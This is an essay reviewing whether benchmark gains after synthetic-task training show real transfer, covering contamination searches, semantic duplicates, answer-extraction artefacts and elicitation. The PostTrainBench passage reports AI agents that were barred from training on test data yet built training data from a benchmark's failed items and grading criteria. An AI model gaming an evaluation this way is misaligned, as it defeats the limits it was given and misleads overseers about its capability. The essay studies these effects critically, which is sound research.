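# Do gains on outside benchmarks show that a model trained on synthetic tasks learned a transferable skill?

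## What a gain on an external benchmark can mean

In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to do customer support in a simulated computer-parts shop. Its pass rate on unseen tasks from the same simulation rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. They also reported smaller gains on benchmarks built by other people, including 4.5 points on a test of function calls and 7.4 points on a test of retail customer service. They concluded that the training had produced capabilities that generalise.

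After a language model is trained on tasks made by a program or another model, its scores on outside benchmarks can rise for several reasons. Developers often take a higher score as evidence that the model learned something general, and they may well be right. But most of the possible causes would produce the same scores before and after training.

### Training tasks and tests

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web. Later stages use smaller, more deliberately chosen datasets, and this is usually where synthetic tasks are used. A synthetic task is a training problem made by a program or a model, usually with an automatic check of the answer. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 programs that generate such tasks, from algebra to common games, each with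 a matching program that checks answers.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleLogic, a program that generates logic puzzles roughly like this one: Alice has fur and a backbone; whoever has both is a mammal; no mammal is a bird. Does it follow that Alice is not a bird, or that Alice is cold-blooded? The program works backwards from several candidate conclusions, normally four, and builds a chain of supporting facts and rules for each. It then leaves one chain whole and breaks each of the others by deleting a single fact or rule or by reversing part of it. This fixes the right answer before the program writes the puzzle in English, with made-up words in place of "mammal" and "bird".

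A developer can train on such puzzles in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. ScaleLogic's checker gives 1 for a correct final answer in the required place and 0 for anything else, including a correct answer in the wrong place. The model therefore learns where to put its answer along with whatever logic it learns.

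Researchers test the trained model in two ways. A held-out split contains unseen problems from the generator or environment that produced the training tasks. Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 such puzzles for each setting. An external benchmark is a test built by others that does not come from the training generator and is not used in training. Wang and colleagues used eight, including MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The model's average score on the eight rose from 49.39% to 60.05% after it was trained on the richest form of the puzzles.

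### Why a held-out split cannot detect overfitting to the generator

Good results on a held-out split show that the model did more than memorise individual training tasks, but they cannot show that it learned anything that applies beyond the generator's own tasks. Suppose a puzzle program always broke the wrong chains at their first fact. A model that learned to inspect only first facts would do as well on the unseen puzzles as on the old ones, because both have the same flaw. (ScaleLogic picks the break at random to prevent this shortcut.) Overfitting to synthetic tasks means improvement that depends on features of the training tasks and disappears when those features change, so a test on a held-out split, which has the same features, cannot reveal it.

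*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) proves a general result for classifiers that choose between two labels. Let Q be the distribution of synthetic inputs and P the distribution of real ones, with the same rule for correct labels in both. Suppose that some region S contains real inputs but no synthetic ones, so that P(S) > 0 and Q(S) = 0. Two classifiers agree everywhere outside S, but inside S one always gives the likelier label and the other always gives the opposite. Their error rates are identical under Q, but under P their error rates on S differ as much as any two classifiers' can. If the model is flexible enough to represent both, no calculation from synthetic data can show which is better, however many synthetic items the tester uses.

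The theorem does not show that ordinary training produces a classifier that does well on synthetic images and badly on real ones. Odunlami and colleagues had to build one deliberately, by training it on correctly labelled synthetic images mixed with real photographs whose labels they had inverted. It made about 0.5% errors on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. When they trained 90 ordinary network designs on synthetic images alone, the networks with higher error rates on synthetic images also tended to have higher error rates on real ones, with a squared correlation as high as 0.92 for one image generator. So a held-out score usually gives some information about performance elsewhere, but does not guarantee it.

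In image classification, the gap between accuracy on held-out synthetic pictures and accuracy on real photographs can be large without any sabotage. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, trained a standard classifier on pictures from the image generator Qwen-Image. It recognised 97.9% of held-out pictures from that generator but only 9.9% of real photographs, compared with 73.0% for the same design trained on photographs. Training on pictures from the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave a held-out score of 79.6% and a score on photographs of 45.5%, so choosing the training set with the higher held-out score would have produced the worse classifier of photographs.

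Language models can show the same reversal even when the test tasks are much closer to the training tasks. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model by RL on 13 task families from Reasoning Gym and compared it with a model trained to imitate a larger one. On new problems from those 13 families, the imitation-trained model scored 92.2% and the RL model 85.2%. On ten other families from the same library, the imitation-trained model scored only 63.2%, while the RL model scored 79.9%.

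*Fara-1.5* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, treats success on held-out tasks only as a sanity check that the simulated environments can be learned. It tests transfer to live websites separately.

### Out-of-distribution, but relative to what?

Researchers often call an external benchmark out-of-distribution, meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data. Because a language model has more than one training set, the term is ambiguous unless they specify which one they mean. MATH-500 is clearly out-of-distribution for training on puzzles about furry vertebrates, but the model may have already seen the same or similar problems in pretraining.

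*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models had memorised benchmark problems by giving them the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, reproduced the missing 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, neither model did this for any problem. The most likely explanation is that the MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. If a developer trained that model on logic puzzles and then tested it on MATH-500, the model would probably have seen the problems in pretraining, even though they weren't in the puzzle training. This finding is a reason for caution about the ScaleLogic gain but does not refute it, because Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a later model in the same family that Wu and colleagues did not test.

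Outsiders often cannot tell whether a test item is new to a model, because many developers keep their pretraining data private. A 2022 review, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, raised this problem early. It added that researchers can still check how the test relates to the later training stage, but that few studies do. Researchers cannot be certain that a test is new to a model trained on trillions of words of web text, so those who need that certainty sometimes train a model from scratch. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), for example, a small model learns only from machine-written stories, which should contain no typing errors, and is then tested on text with errors added.

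### Five explanations

Developers usually prefer to explain a gain as evidence of a transferable skill, meaning a way of solving problems that the model learned in training and that also works on tasks that differ from the training tasks in content, format and interface. For example, a model trained on ScaleLogic might have learned to complete a long chain of deductions without missing a step, and then do the same in a geometry problem.

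A more modest possibility is elicitation, in which the model could already solve many of the benchmark's problems and training made it do so more reliably, without adding a new ability. The best-known evidence is that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers, according to the synthesis *Checking the Checkers* (2026). The cause is still disputed, and the effect did not carry over to some other model families. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) interprets such training as making the model's existing behaviour more usable.

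A gain can also come from training data that resembles the benchmark. The extreme case is contamination, where the data contains test items or close equivalents. These include semantic duplicates, which are worded differently from the test items but can be solved by the same method, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on one reasoning benchmark by up to 22 points but left accuracy on a related one about the same, which the paper calls shallow generalization. Training data can also resemble a benchmark less closely. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), agents trained on generated websites improved on three external benchmarks, with the largest gains on the two whose sites were built most like the training sites. A general skill would explain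 the gain on the third benchmark, and shared structure would explain why the gains on the other two were larger. How much structure two tasks can share before success on both stops being impressive is a matter of taste.

A gain can also be a measurement artefact, meaning that the score rises without any improvement in the model's competence. Most benchmarks use a program called an answer extractor to find the answer in the model's text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models trained with RL on mathematics with their starting points on other subjects. One model tended to state its answer in a sentence before training, and afterwards more often put it in the box that some extractors look for. On 500 science questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with an extractor that read only the box, but 9.8 points on the same outputs with one that accepted either form. Prompt wording and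 chance can have similar effects. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), average mathematics accuracy was 44.5% before training and between 44.0% and 46.8% after training on one of seven puzzle types. Some mathematics benchmarks have only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

The last explanation is that the model learned a habit that raises scores on graded tests but isn't the skill in question. On a multiple-choice test with four options and no penalty for errors, a model that used to leave hard questions blank and now guesses will get, on average, a quarter of those questions right. The extractor reads its answers correctly, but the model knows nothing new. A less trivial example is persistence. On one external benchmark, the Corecraft model took 33.2 turns per task after training, up from 27.9, which could be better working practice or just more tries. *From Approximation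 to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution on which a language model is tested. On that view, a model can specialise in how tests award points, as it can in a subject.

These explanations predict different results on control benchmarks and in control runs. A control benchmark is a related test on which a real skill should also raise the score. A control run is a second training run that differs from the first only in the ingredient being tested. For instance, it might use a random reward or a format-only reward, which is given for the required layout whether or not the answer is right. The table also uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

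| Explanation | Prediction for other benchmarks | Prediction for control runs |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable skill | Gains also appear on control benchmarks that need the skill but differ in content, format and interface, including tests newer than the model | Random rewards, format-only rewards and tasks that do not exercise the skill all give much smaller gains |
| Elicitation | Gains appear where the starting model already succeeded now and then; pass@k at large k barely rises | Weak or even random rewards can recover much of the gain, and the result depends heavily on the starting model |
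| Training data that resembles the benchmark | Gains concentrate on the target and its near relatives; other control benchmarks and newly written tests stay flat | Removing the resembling tasks removes the gain; if the resemblance lies in the pretraining data, a run without a useful signal may still show it |
| Measurement artefact | Gains follow the scoring method from benchmark to benchmark and shrink under another extractor or prompt; chance gains follow no pattern | A format-only reward reproduces a format gain; a repeat with a new random seed does not reproduce a chance gain |
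| Habit that pays on graded tests | Gains appear wherever the habit pays, even on tests that do not need the named skill, and turn into losses where it costs points | Unrelated tasks that reward the same habit reproduce the gain; so may an instruction to the starting model to adopt it |

No single result is enough to show what caused a gain. For example, a gain after training with random rewards could mean that training elicited a skill the model already had, or that the model had memorised test items in its pretraining data. Telling these apart requires a benchmark newer than the model.

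### Real competence and its cause

Discussions of transfer often merge two questions. The first is whether the trained model solves more problems of the relevant kind when the measurement is fair and the problems are new to it. The second is whether the content of the synthetic tasks and the checker's verdicts caused the improvement.

Whether a model improved and whether its synthetic tasks caused the improvement are separate questions. If a random reward would have produced the same improvement on fresh problems, the model is better, but the carefully made tasks deserve little credit. In Lyu's case, training led the models to put their answers in the box, but most of the reported gain was not a gain in competence. A company that wants to deploy a model often needs to know only whether it improved, but one about to pay for another thousand simulated workplaces needs to know whether the tasks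 caused the improvement, which a comparison of the same model before and after training cannot show. Mehta and colleagues left comparisons with altered versions of their environment to future work. Wang and colleagues found that neither SFT nor RL with rewards unrelated to correctness reproduced ScaleLogic's gains. This is good evidence about what caused the gains, but it does not establish that the benchmark problems were new to the model.

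Several of the five explanations can be true at once, so each may account for only part of the gain. Lyu shows how to compute the share that comes from format. Let g_rep be the gain measured with the original extractor, and g_fix the gain measured on the same outputs with a single even-handed extractor. The format gain is g_rep − g_fix, and its share is (g_rep − g_fix) / g_rep. For the 500 science questions, this gives 20.8 / 30.6, or 68%. Across three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each, the share was 82%. For a pair with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, it was close to zero, so a share measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

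Skill, elicitation, resemblance and habit could each still explain some or all of the 9.8 points that remained on the science questions. Their contributions will be harder to separate because the causes can depend on one another. For example, a model that has learned to keep working for longer gains most on problems it has the ability to finish. Removing either the persistence or the ability would remove most of that gain, so nearly all of it could be attributed to either one.

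## Checking whether the training data already covered the benchmark

Training data that resembles the benchmark is the only one of the five explanations for a gain that developers can investigate without another training run, because they already have the data. To do so, they list all of the model's training data, search it for copies and near copies of the test items, judge which of those reveal the solution, and publish the counts.

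### Listing what the model learned from

Between pretraining and RL, many language models go through midtraining (more text prediction, on a smaller and better-chosen collection), SFT, and preference tuning, in which they learn to favour the better of two answers. Test items can enter the training data at any stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of models with published training data, explains that the developers concentrated their search for test items on midtraining because earlier studies suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, then reported exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grid puzzles, in Olmo 3's RL data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. Knowing the stage also helps to estimate how much the copies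 could have raised the score. Olmo's ZebraLogic score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% during preference tuning, on data without such copies, and it rose only to 32.9% during RL.

For synthetic tasks, the check has to cover both the documents the tasks came from and the model that generated the tasks. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes two ways public test problems could reach a model fine-tuned only on synthetic physics tasks. The problems might have been in the model's pretraining data, or they might have been in the training data of the larger model that generated the tasks, which then reproduced memorized material in them. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) checked their source documents and removed the vulnerability records that appeared in their test sets before generating any cybersecurity training data.

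### Searching for copies and near copies

An exact duplicate is a training text that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. Developers look for these by searching for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or word pieces, that occur in both the training data and the benchmark. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search of all the K2-Horizon models' training data for shared runs of eight, with more weight given to rare runs. The worst-affected dataset had matches in 0.026% of its documents. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports 17 contaminated documents among 159.6 million synthetic ones, in all of which the generator had repeated benchmark questions verbatim, and concludes that all the reported scores are trustworthy.

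The share of training documents that contain a test item is not very informative, because a benchmark is tiny compared with a training corpus. Five hundred documents could hold every problem in MATH-500 and still make up only 0.0003% of the QVAC corpus. The share of test items that have a copy in the corpus is more useful. *QVAC Genesis III* also reports this figure, which is 3 of 56,168 questions for one benchmark and none for another.

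An n-gram search also misses reworded questions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that web text had 841 matching documents per billion tokens (word pieces) before a model rephrased it and 735 afterwards, and calls the remaining contamination negligible. But rephrasing breaks up the runs of words that the search looks for, so the match rate would probably fall even if every test question were still there in reworded form.

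Developers find near copies with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measure the similarity of two lists a and b by the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way. Some developers apply a fixed cut-off, and *Optimsyn* (2026) uses 0.85. In Olmo's data, almost none of the pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were semantic duplicates, while 60% to 85% of those above 0.8 were. The values depend on the embedding model, but with a pattern like this, any single cut-off either misses many duplicates or removes many harmless texts.

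So a person or a language model next reads the closest pairs and decides whether they are duplicates. This judge makes mistakes too, which developers can measure by planting duplicates. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The developers made more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases, translations and more abstract restatements. They mixed these with a similar number of unrelated questions from the same fields and measured how well their pipeline told the two groups apart.

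Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of such a check in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*. They compared 1,535 synthetic computer tasks with 3,251 test items and found no shared run of 13 words. They then ranked the pairs by shared words and phrases, and a language model read 190 of the highest-ranked pairs and found no duplicates. This is good evidence that the tasks contain no light rewrites of test items. It is weaker evidence against semantic duplicates, because the model read only 190 of about 5 million possible pairs, and ranking by shared words tends to place differently worded duplicates low. They also defined a duplicate narrowly, as a copy, a minor paraphrase, or the same problem with the names changed. The check covered only the new tasks, not the data used earlier to train the model they started from.

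A good report gives the number of removals for each training set and each benchmark, as *MeditronFO* (2026) does for a medical model. *MeditronFO* reports removing 4,113 of 216,285 rows from a curated set of questions and 18 of 24,061 from a set of synthetic patient cases. A report should also state how many pairs the judge read and how often the judge was wrong, because a result of "none found" means little without those figures.

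### When the pretraining data are closed

Most developers who train on synthetic tasks start from another developer's model and cannot search its pretraining data, but they can search the training data they added. If they find no test items there, this shows that their training did not introduce them. It may still have made the model better at using any that were in the pretraining data.

Some methods examine the model instead of the data. Wu and colleagues tested models with partial problems from MATH-500, and the Nemotron developers used CoDeC to check a trained model for traces of a benchmark. Tests based on verbatim recall are unlikely to detect semantic duplicates, because a model can learn a method without memorising any particular wording of it.

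Developers can also compare public tests with private ones. After RL on synthetic physics problems, the model in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* gained 5.6 and 5.9 points on two sets adapted from public sources and 5.7 points on a private benchmark written by people. If the model had improved on the public sets by remembering problems, its private gain should have been smaller. This is a good argument, but the tests must be large enough to reveal a difference of a few points.

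A model's training data cannot contain direct copies of a test written after the data were collected. *SHELF* (2026) cites evidence that some models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, the older benchmark it was written to match. *SHELF* also uses documents newer than the models it tests, but it claims little more for them than the absence of direct overlap, because new items can still share a source or a style with old ones.

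### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates of benchmark problems. They counted a training text as a duplicate if it posed the same task as the benchmark problem or a more general one, or if it supplied the key idea for the solution. They computed embeddings for 1% of the pretraining and midtraining data and all of the SFT, preference and RL data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For every problem in CodeForces (competitive programming) and MBPP (short Python exercises for beginners), they took the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets and had a language model judge 100 of them. A stronger model rechecked the pairs that the first model marked as duplicates.

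They found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. They call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and because, among pairs in which the training problem was the more general one, their judge missed 30.4% for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. But the judge also wrongly labelled up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates in a hand-labelled sample. With 100 candidates per problem, even a 1% false-positive rate would give 63% of problems at least one false duplicate. This hardly matters for MBPP, since about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates. The 75.9% for CodeForces depends more on how many errors the second model caught, because the closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of problems.

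The definition of a duplicate matters more than the error rate. In 63.2% of the CodeForces duplicates and 42.9% of the MBPP ones, the two problem statements differed and only the algorithm was the same. One MBPP problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but noticing this is arguably part of the skill that a programming test should measure. So the 75.9% is better read as the share of problems whose method the training data covered than as the share whose answers leaked.

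Spiesberger and colleagues then applied standard filters to the pairs they had confirmed.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5's published procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| GPT-4's match on 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's match on 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's published procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

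The comparison somewhat understates how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered part of this data and removed the duplicates that were easiest to catch. Still, a real model was trained on the duplicates that remained, and more filters of the same type would have missed about nine-tenths of them. Of the nine model releases surveyed, eight describe only text matching. The ninth, Gemini 2.5, mentions a semantic check but doesn't explain it.

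### What training on duplicates does to scores

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, with step-by-step solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the fine-tuned model on both halves and on a control benchmark. For MuSR, a set of 250 murder mysteries that a program builds from trees of clues, they made semantic duplicates by writing a new story from the same tree or by changing branches that don't affect who the murderer is.

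| Benchmark and training data | Accuracy before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Control benchmark, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | TrueDetective, 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic (three versions) | 66.0% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | TrueDetective, 28.3% → 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | ARC-Challenge, 50.1% → 49.5% |
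| ZebraLogic, semantic (four versions) | 36.9% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | ARC-Challenge, 50.1% → 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP, exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | HumanEval, 55.3% → 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | HumanEval, 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both the half it trained on and the unseen half, so it cannot simply have memorised the training mysteries. It learned something that works on any MuSR mystery. A search for duplicates would not have detected this, because even a perfect filter would have found no copies of the unseen half in the training data.

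Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because accuracy did not change on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles. Olmo 3 scored 28% on that test, close to the 24% or so expected from random guessing. A model that cannot do a test at all may fail to improve on it even after learning something relevant, so the unchanged score is weak evidence, as they acknowledge. ARC-Challenge, the control for ZebraLogic, consists of science questions, so it would be unlikely to show a gain in solving grid puzzles. Another problem with the ZebraLogic runs is that Olmo's RL data already contained about half the benchmark.

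They also fine-tuned the model on the texts in Olmo's corpus with the embeddings closest to MuSR's, which barely changed its accuracy. They conclude that topic similarity does not explain the gain. But none of those texts resembled a MuSR problem, and the highest similarity was only about 0.4, so the comparison rules out less than it seems to. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the worked solutions, accuracy reached 81–83% instead of 86–87%, so some of the gain may have come from imitating a better reasoner.

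HumanEval was the only control on which the starting model did reasonably well at a task close to the target, and its result was the opposite of the other controls. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP, the model gained 11.7 points on HumanEval, more than the 7.2 points it gained on the unseen half of MBPP. Those gains are about 2.2 and 1.5 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, so neither is very certain. But the pattern looks more like ordinary learning of Python than like shallow generalization. The semantic duplicates were new, tested solutions with a comment above each line, which is good teaching material whatever benchmark it came from. Training on exact duplicates raised the seen half by 16.6 points and the unseen half by only 2.4, which looks much more like memorization.

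### A realistic dose

Real training data contain far fewer duplicates than these experiments used. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training texts were semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem. To match that rate for MuSR, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary SFT examples with duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, models trained on this mixture scored higher on the other 125 mysteries than models trained only on ordinary examples. The difference was 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

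The Olmo result is the least convincing of the three. After five passes, the clean version scored 57.4% and the contaminated one 56.5%. By the tenth, the clean version had fallen to 51.0% and the contaminated one had risen to 62.4%, so slightly more than half of the gap opened because the clean run got worse. The Qwen results are better evidence, because both models improved in their clean runs and still ended about ten points behind the contaminated runs. Qwen3 also improved modestly on TrueDetective.

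Calling the dose realistic also needs some qualification. The dose comes from MBPP, whose exercises are so elementary that any large collection of code will contain most of them, while MuSR had no duplicates in Olmo's data. Half the mysteries also had their four duplicates in the training set at the same time, so murder mysteries made up 5% of it. The experiment shows that duplicates could add ten points on a benchmark as heavily duplicated as MBPP, but not that they add as much on a typical benchmark.

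The study also did not cover RL environments, where much of today's synthetic training happens. The effect may be larger or smaller there because the model has no worked solutions to imitate.

### Copying a benchmark without copying its items

The MuSR result implies that a generator can prepare a model for a benchmark without reproducing any of its problems, as long as it produces problems of the same type. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), AI agents did this deliberately. Each agent had ten hours to train a small model for a named benchmark and was forbidden to train on the test data. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, looked up which items its model had failed on a function-calling test and wrote training data for those failure patterns. Another, running on Kimi K2.5, took the themes and grading criteria from a health benchmark's files and wrote data to match.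 *PostTrainBench* counted both as contamination, although a search for copied items might have found nothing.

Developers can train on problems that resemble a benchmark's without breaking any rule. GSM-∞, a program that generates arithmetic word problems, uses templates that imitate the common themes of GSM8K. This design suits a program meant to extend GSM8K, but a gain on GSM8K after training on GSM-∞ would be weak evidence of transfer.

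Even careful developers can't remove this kind of resemblance completely. Ovadia and colleagues kept multiple-choice questions out of their synthetic data because most of their benchmarks use that format, and they ran a 13-gram filter over everything. Their smaller model gained 13.1 points on average across the cybersecurity benchmarks. But one of their generators prompts a model to explain why a software flaw has a particular severity score or belongs to a particular class of weakness. Two of the benchmarks test exactly those severity scores and classes, so the training task is nearly the same as the test task even though the records are different.

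Evidence about whether a benchmark influenced the design of the synthetic tasks has to come from the history of the generator, because searching the training data can't settle the question. Developers can state which benchmarks they looked at while choosing task types, templates and prompts, and keep at least one benchmark that nobody consulted. They can also give the model trained on synthetic tasks and the comparison model the same practice with the task type before comparing them.

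### Training on facts that are not true

Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tried to design their training data so that it would not overlap with the benchmarks. They studied questions that require several facts in sequence, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" Their main generator, PhantomWiki, produces a fictional world of 25 people, an encyclopedia-style article about each person, and questions and answers based on their family ties and friendships. They trained models with RL on about 10,000 questions from 31 such worlds. They also ran separate experiments with GSM-∞ and two Reasoning Gym generators, one about family trees and one about people who always lie or always tell the truth.

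They trained four models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and tested them on five benchmarks, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which are built from Wikipedia. Every prompt contained the articles needed to answer the question. They scored answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. All four models improved on all five benchmarks. Training on PhantomWiki raised the F1 of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, by 56% to 131%. These percentages are large partly because its scores started low, at 0.36 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MuSiQue.

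Kabra and colleagues start from the premise that the invented worlds share no facts with Wikipedia. This is true by construction, so the training did not teach the model any answers. That doesn't show that the model reasons better, because it might have become better at recalling facts from pretraining. They reply that it also improved on unseen invented worlds, where it had nothing to recall. Since those worlds come from the same generators as the training data, a better reply is that the model improved on CofCA, a benchmark whose writers altered the Wikipedia facts so that remembered answers would not help.

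The next premise is that the gains did not come from learning the answer format. Kabra and colleagues tested this by training the models with a format-only reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 0.02 to 0.43 on HotpotQA, so format could account for much of that model's improvement. Qwen3-0.6B hardly changed. They conclude that all of the gain in the Qwen3 and Phi models must come from learning to combine facts, but their figures make this doubtful for Qwen3-1.7B. It rose from 0.59 to 0.64 on HotpotQA with the format-only reward and to 0.67 after full training on GSM-∞. With standard errors of 0.02, the format-only rise could be chance, or it could account for about two-thirds of the gain.

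Even if the gain came from neither facts nor format, that doesn't show that the models learned a new skill. The Qwen3 and Phi models had already trained extensively on synthetic reasoning problems, so the further training may have elicited a skill they already had. Their written reasoning contained more of the correct intermediate answers as training went on, but we would expect that under either explanation. Surprisingly, training on arithmetic word problems also improved answers to questions about Wikipedia articles. This could be due to a very general skill of working in steps or a habit of reading the prompt more carefully.

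Two other results qualify the finding. Transfer was less consistent in the larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although Kabra and colleagues had too little computer memory to train those with the settings that had worked best. Training on real questions also worked better than training on invented ones, and each benchmark's own training set produced the largest gain on that benchmark. A developer could use this gap to estimate roughly how much a close match to the test adds, but the estimate would be too high because real questions also have richer language.

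### Is coverage enough?

Some people would say that this overlap doesn't matter much. If a model will mostly be used to write short Python functions, then its developers should train it on short Python functions, and it is not a problem that MBPP contains the same ones. Spiesberger and colleagues take this objection seriously. On this view, developers now mainly try to include every common task in the training data, rather than build models that can handle unfamiliar tasks. Users who get a correct answer have little reason to care whether the model had seen something similar.

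Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a legitimate aim. They reply that developers should then say so, because the score no longer measures performance on problems that are new to the model, and that even very good coverage may not be equivalent to the ability to handle such problems. How much this matters depends on how well the training covered the work that the benchmark stands for. Let b be the share of benchmark tasks of a type that the training covered, and w the same share for the real work. If the model's accuracy is a on covered types and u on others, in both places, then the benchmark overstates its accuracy at work by

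(b × a + (1 − b) × u) − (w × a + (1 − w) × u) = (b − w)(a − u).

The error is zero when training covers the work as thoroughly as it covers the benchmark. That may be nearly true for a model that only classifies software flaws, and in that case the objection holds. But suppose training covered the whole benchmark and a fifth of the work, and accuracy is 87% on covered types and 66% on the rest, which were the MuSR scores after and before training. The benchmark would then overstate accuracy at work by about 17 points. Developers usually have a good idea of how much of a benchmark their training covered, because they can search their data for it, but they have hardly any idea of how much of the work it covered.

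## Measuring the gain: answer format, prompts and chance

A gain is the difference between two measured scores, so an error in either score becomes part of the gain. In several published cases that researchers rechecked, the starting score had the larger error. A model that has only been pretrained may put its answers where the grading program doesn't read them, or respond badly to the prompt, and training on almost any task can correct both problems. Scores also vary by chance, and developers can make that variation look like a gain by choosing which scores to publish.

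### Correct answers in the wrong place

A benchmark harness is the program that sends questions to a model, limits the length of its responses and marks them. To mark a response, it first extracts the final answer. On mathematics tests, it usually looks for that answer in a "box", a typesetting command that draws a frame around it. In Lyu's example, an ARC-Challenge question about a runner's average speed, the model ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." before RL and put the letter B in a box afterwards. Both answers are right, but a harness that reads only the box marks the first one wrong.

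Suppose a model gets half of a benchmark's questions right both before and after training, but boxes 60% of its answers before and 98% after. If the grader only gives credit for boxed answers, and the model is equally likely to box right and wrong answers, the measured score rises from 30% to 49%.

The training tasks need only share an answer format with the benchmark. A model that learned to box its answers during RL on logic puzzles may keep boxing them on chemistry or law questions. SFT on examples with boxed answers can have the same effect.

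More generous marking can't fix every failure of this kind. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by RL on a single algebra problem, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 72.8%. Before training, the model boxed an answer in only about 60% of its responses. When they had another language model look for the correct answer anywhere in the response, the starting score was still only 35.8%, because most of the responses without a box contained no correct answer. This may be because as many as 40% of the model's responses ended in repeated text. A better prompt might have helped the model reach an answer.

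### Marking the same responses twice

Lyu used pairs of models that other groups had released. Each pair consisted of a base model, which had only been pretrained, and a version of it trained further by RL with automatically checked answers, mostly in mathematics. Lyu examined the gains on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside that training: MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which cover many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge.

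Lyu had the models answer 500 questions from each of these benchmarks under two prompts, one of which asked for a boxed letter, and then marked the stored responses with several extractors. Four came from public code, and Lyu wrote another to treat both models in a pair alike. It looks for an option letter in the box, then after phrases such as "the answer is", then alone on a line, and marks the response wrong if it finds none. Because the responses stayed the same, any difference between two extractors' results came from the marking.

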